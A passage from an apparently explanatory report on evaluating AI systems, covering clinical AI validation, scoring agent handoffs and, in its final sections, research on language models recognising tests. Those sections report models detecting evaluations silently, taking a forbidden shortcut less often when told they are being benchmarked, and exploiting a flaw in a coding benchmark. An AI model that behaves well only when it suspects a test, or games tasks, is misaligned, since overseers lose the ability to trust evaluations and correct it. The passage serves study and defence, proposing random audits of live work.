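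A system with regulatory approval still needs to go through these stages. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* (Lundström and Lindvall, 2022) cites a test of three commercial mammography systems in which two had trouble at a new site. It advises hospitals to validate a system locally before using it and then keep monitoring it. It also describes an overruling log, which records each time a clinician changes or discards the AI's result. A sudden rise in overrulings could mean that the data have shifted, but it could also mean that a new clinician has joined or that staff disagree about good practice.

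Software can also monitor the model's output for changes, such as a rise in the share of cases it escalates. Lundström and Lindvall warn that this misses any drop in accuracy that doesn't alter the overall pattern of the model's answers. Audits are therefore still needed even when the escalation rate is steady.

The designers of a randomised trial have to choose what to randomise. The Swedish mammography trial in Section 4 randomised women, which gives large groups, but the same radiologists may work in both. If using the AI changes how they read the other mammograms, the trial will understate or overstate the AI's effect. Randomising whole clinics avoids this but needs many clinics. Few systems are tested in randomised trials. Ashour and El-Banna found that weak testing at outside hospitals was one of the main limitations of research on AI triage, and they call for prospective studies at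 several sites before routine use.

### Scoring an agent's whole episode

An agent hands over partway through a task, so a test that stops at the handoff misses much of what can go wrong. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate sessions with human handoffs?* (2025), a practical guide for developers, recommends recording the session until the user's problem is solved or the session ends. The record should include why the agent handed over, what information it passed on, how long the user waited, what the person who took over did and whether they had enough context. According to the guide, many failures occur at the handoff because the agent hands over too early, too late or without the necessary context.

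Suppose two agents each handle 100 refund requests. The first settles 70 and hands over 30, which take staff four minutes each. The second settles 80 and hands over 20, but it has often cancelled the wrong order before handing over, so each of these requests takes staff 15 minutes. The second agent has the lower escalation rate but uses 300 minutes of staff time instead of 120. A tester would also need to check how many customers whose requests were counted as settled wrote in again the next day.

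A single-choice test such as the one in *Act or Escalate?* can't detect any of this, but it is an easy way to find the point at which a model switches from acting to escalating. In a sandbox, testers can also find out what would have happened without a handoff. They save the agent's state at the moment of the handoff and let a copy carry on alone. If the copy usually finishes the job correctly, the agent is handing off too early.

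### When the model suspects a test

Unlike a classifier that reads patients' images, a language model can often distinguish a test from real use. An agent that asks for approval only when it detects signs of being checked would pass every pre-release test described above.

Models are good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Li and colleagues measured only this ability, not whether a model thinks about being tested during its work and acts on the thought.

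Reading what a model writes won't settle whether it recognised a test, because it can do so without saying so. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs of recognition there instead. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding of such signs on about 26% of problems in a standard coding test, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

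The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a test of Claude Fable 5.2 on a task built to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison used one artificial task. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in an ordinary coding benchmark, so recognising a test doesn't make it behave well everywhere.

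*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Developers could help by publishing how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

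These studies measured recognition and shortcuts, so the effect on escalation is still unknown. An organisation can estimate it for its own agent by copying peralice's comparison, running the same tasks with and without a line announcing a test and comparing how often the agent asks for help. If the rates differ, neither is a safe guide to real use, and a large difference would be a clear warning. Matching rates would be only weak reassurance, because the agent may have recognised the test without the line.

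Random audits of live work make it hard for an agent to behave well only in the cases that someone will check. If the organisation draws the sample after the agent has finished, the agent can't tell while working which cases will be audited, even if it knows that audits happen.
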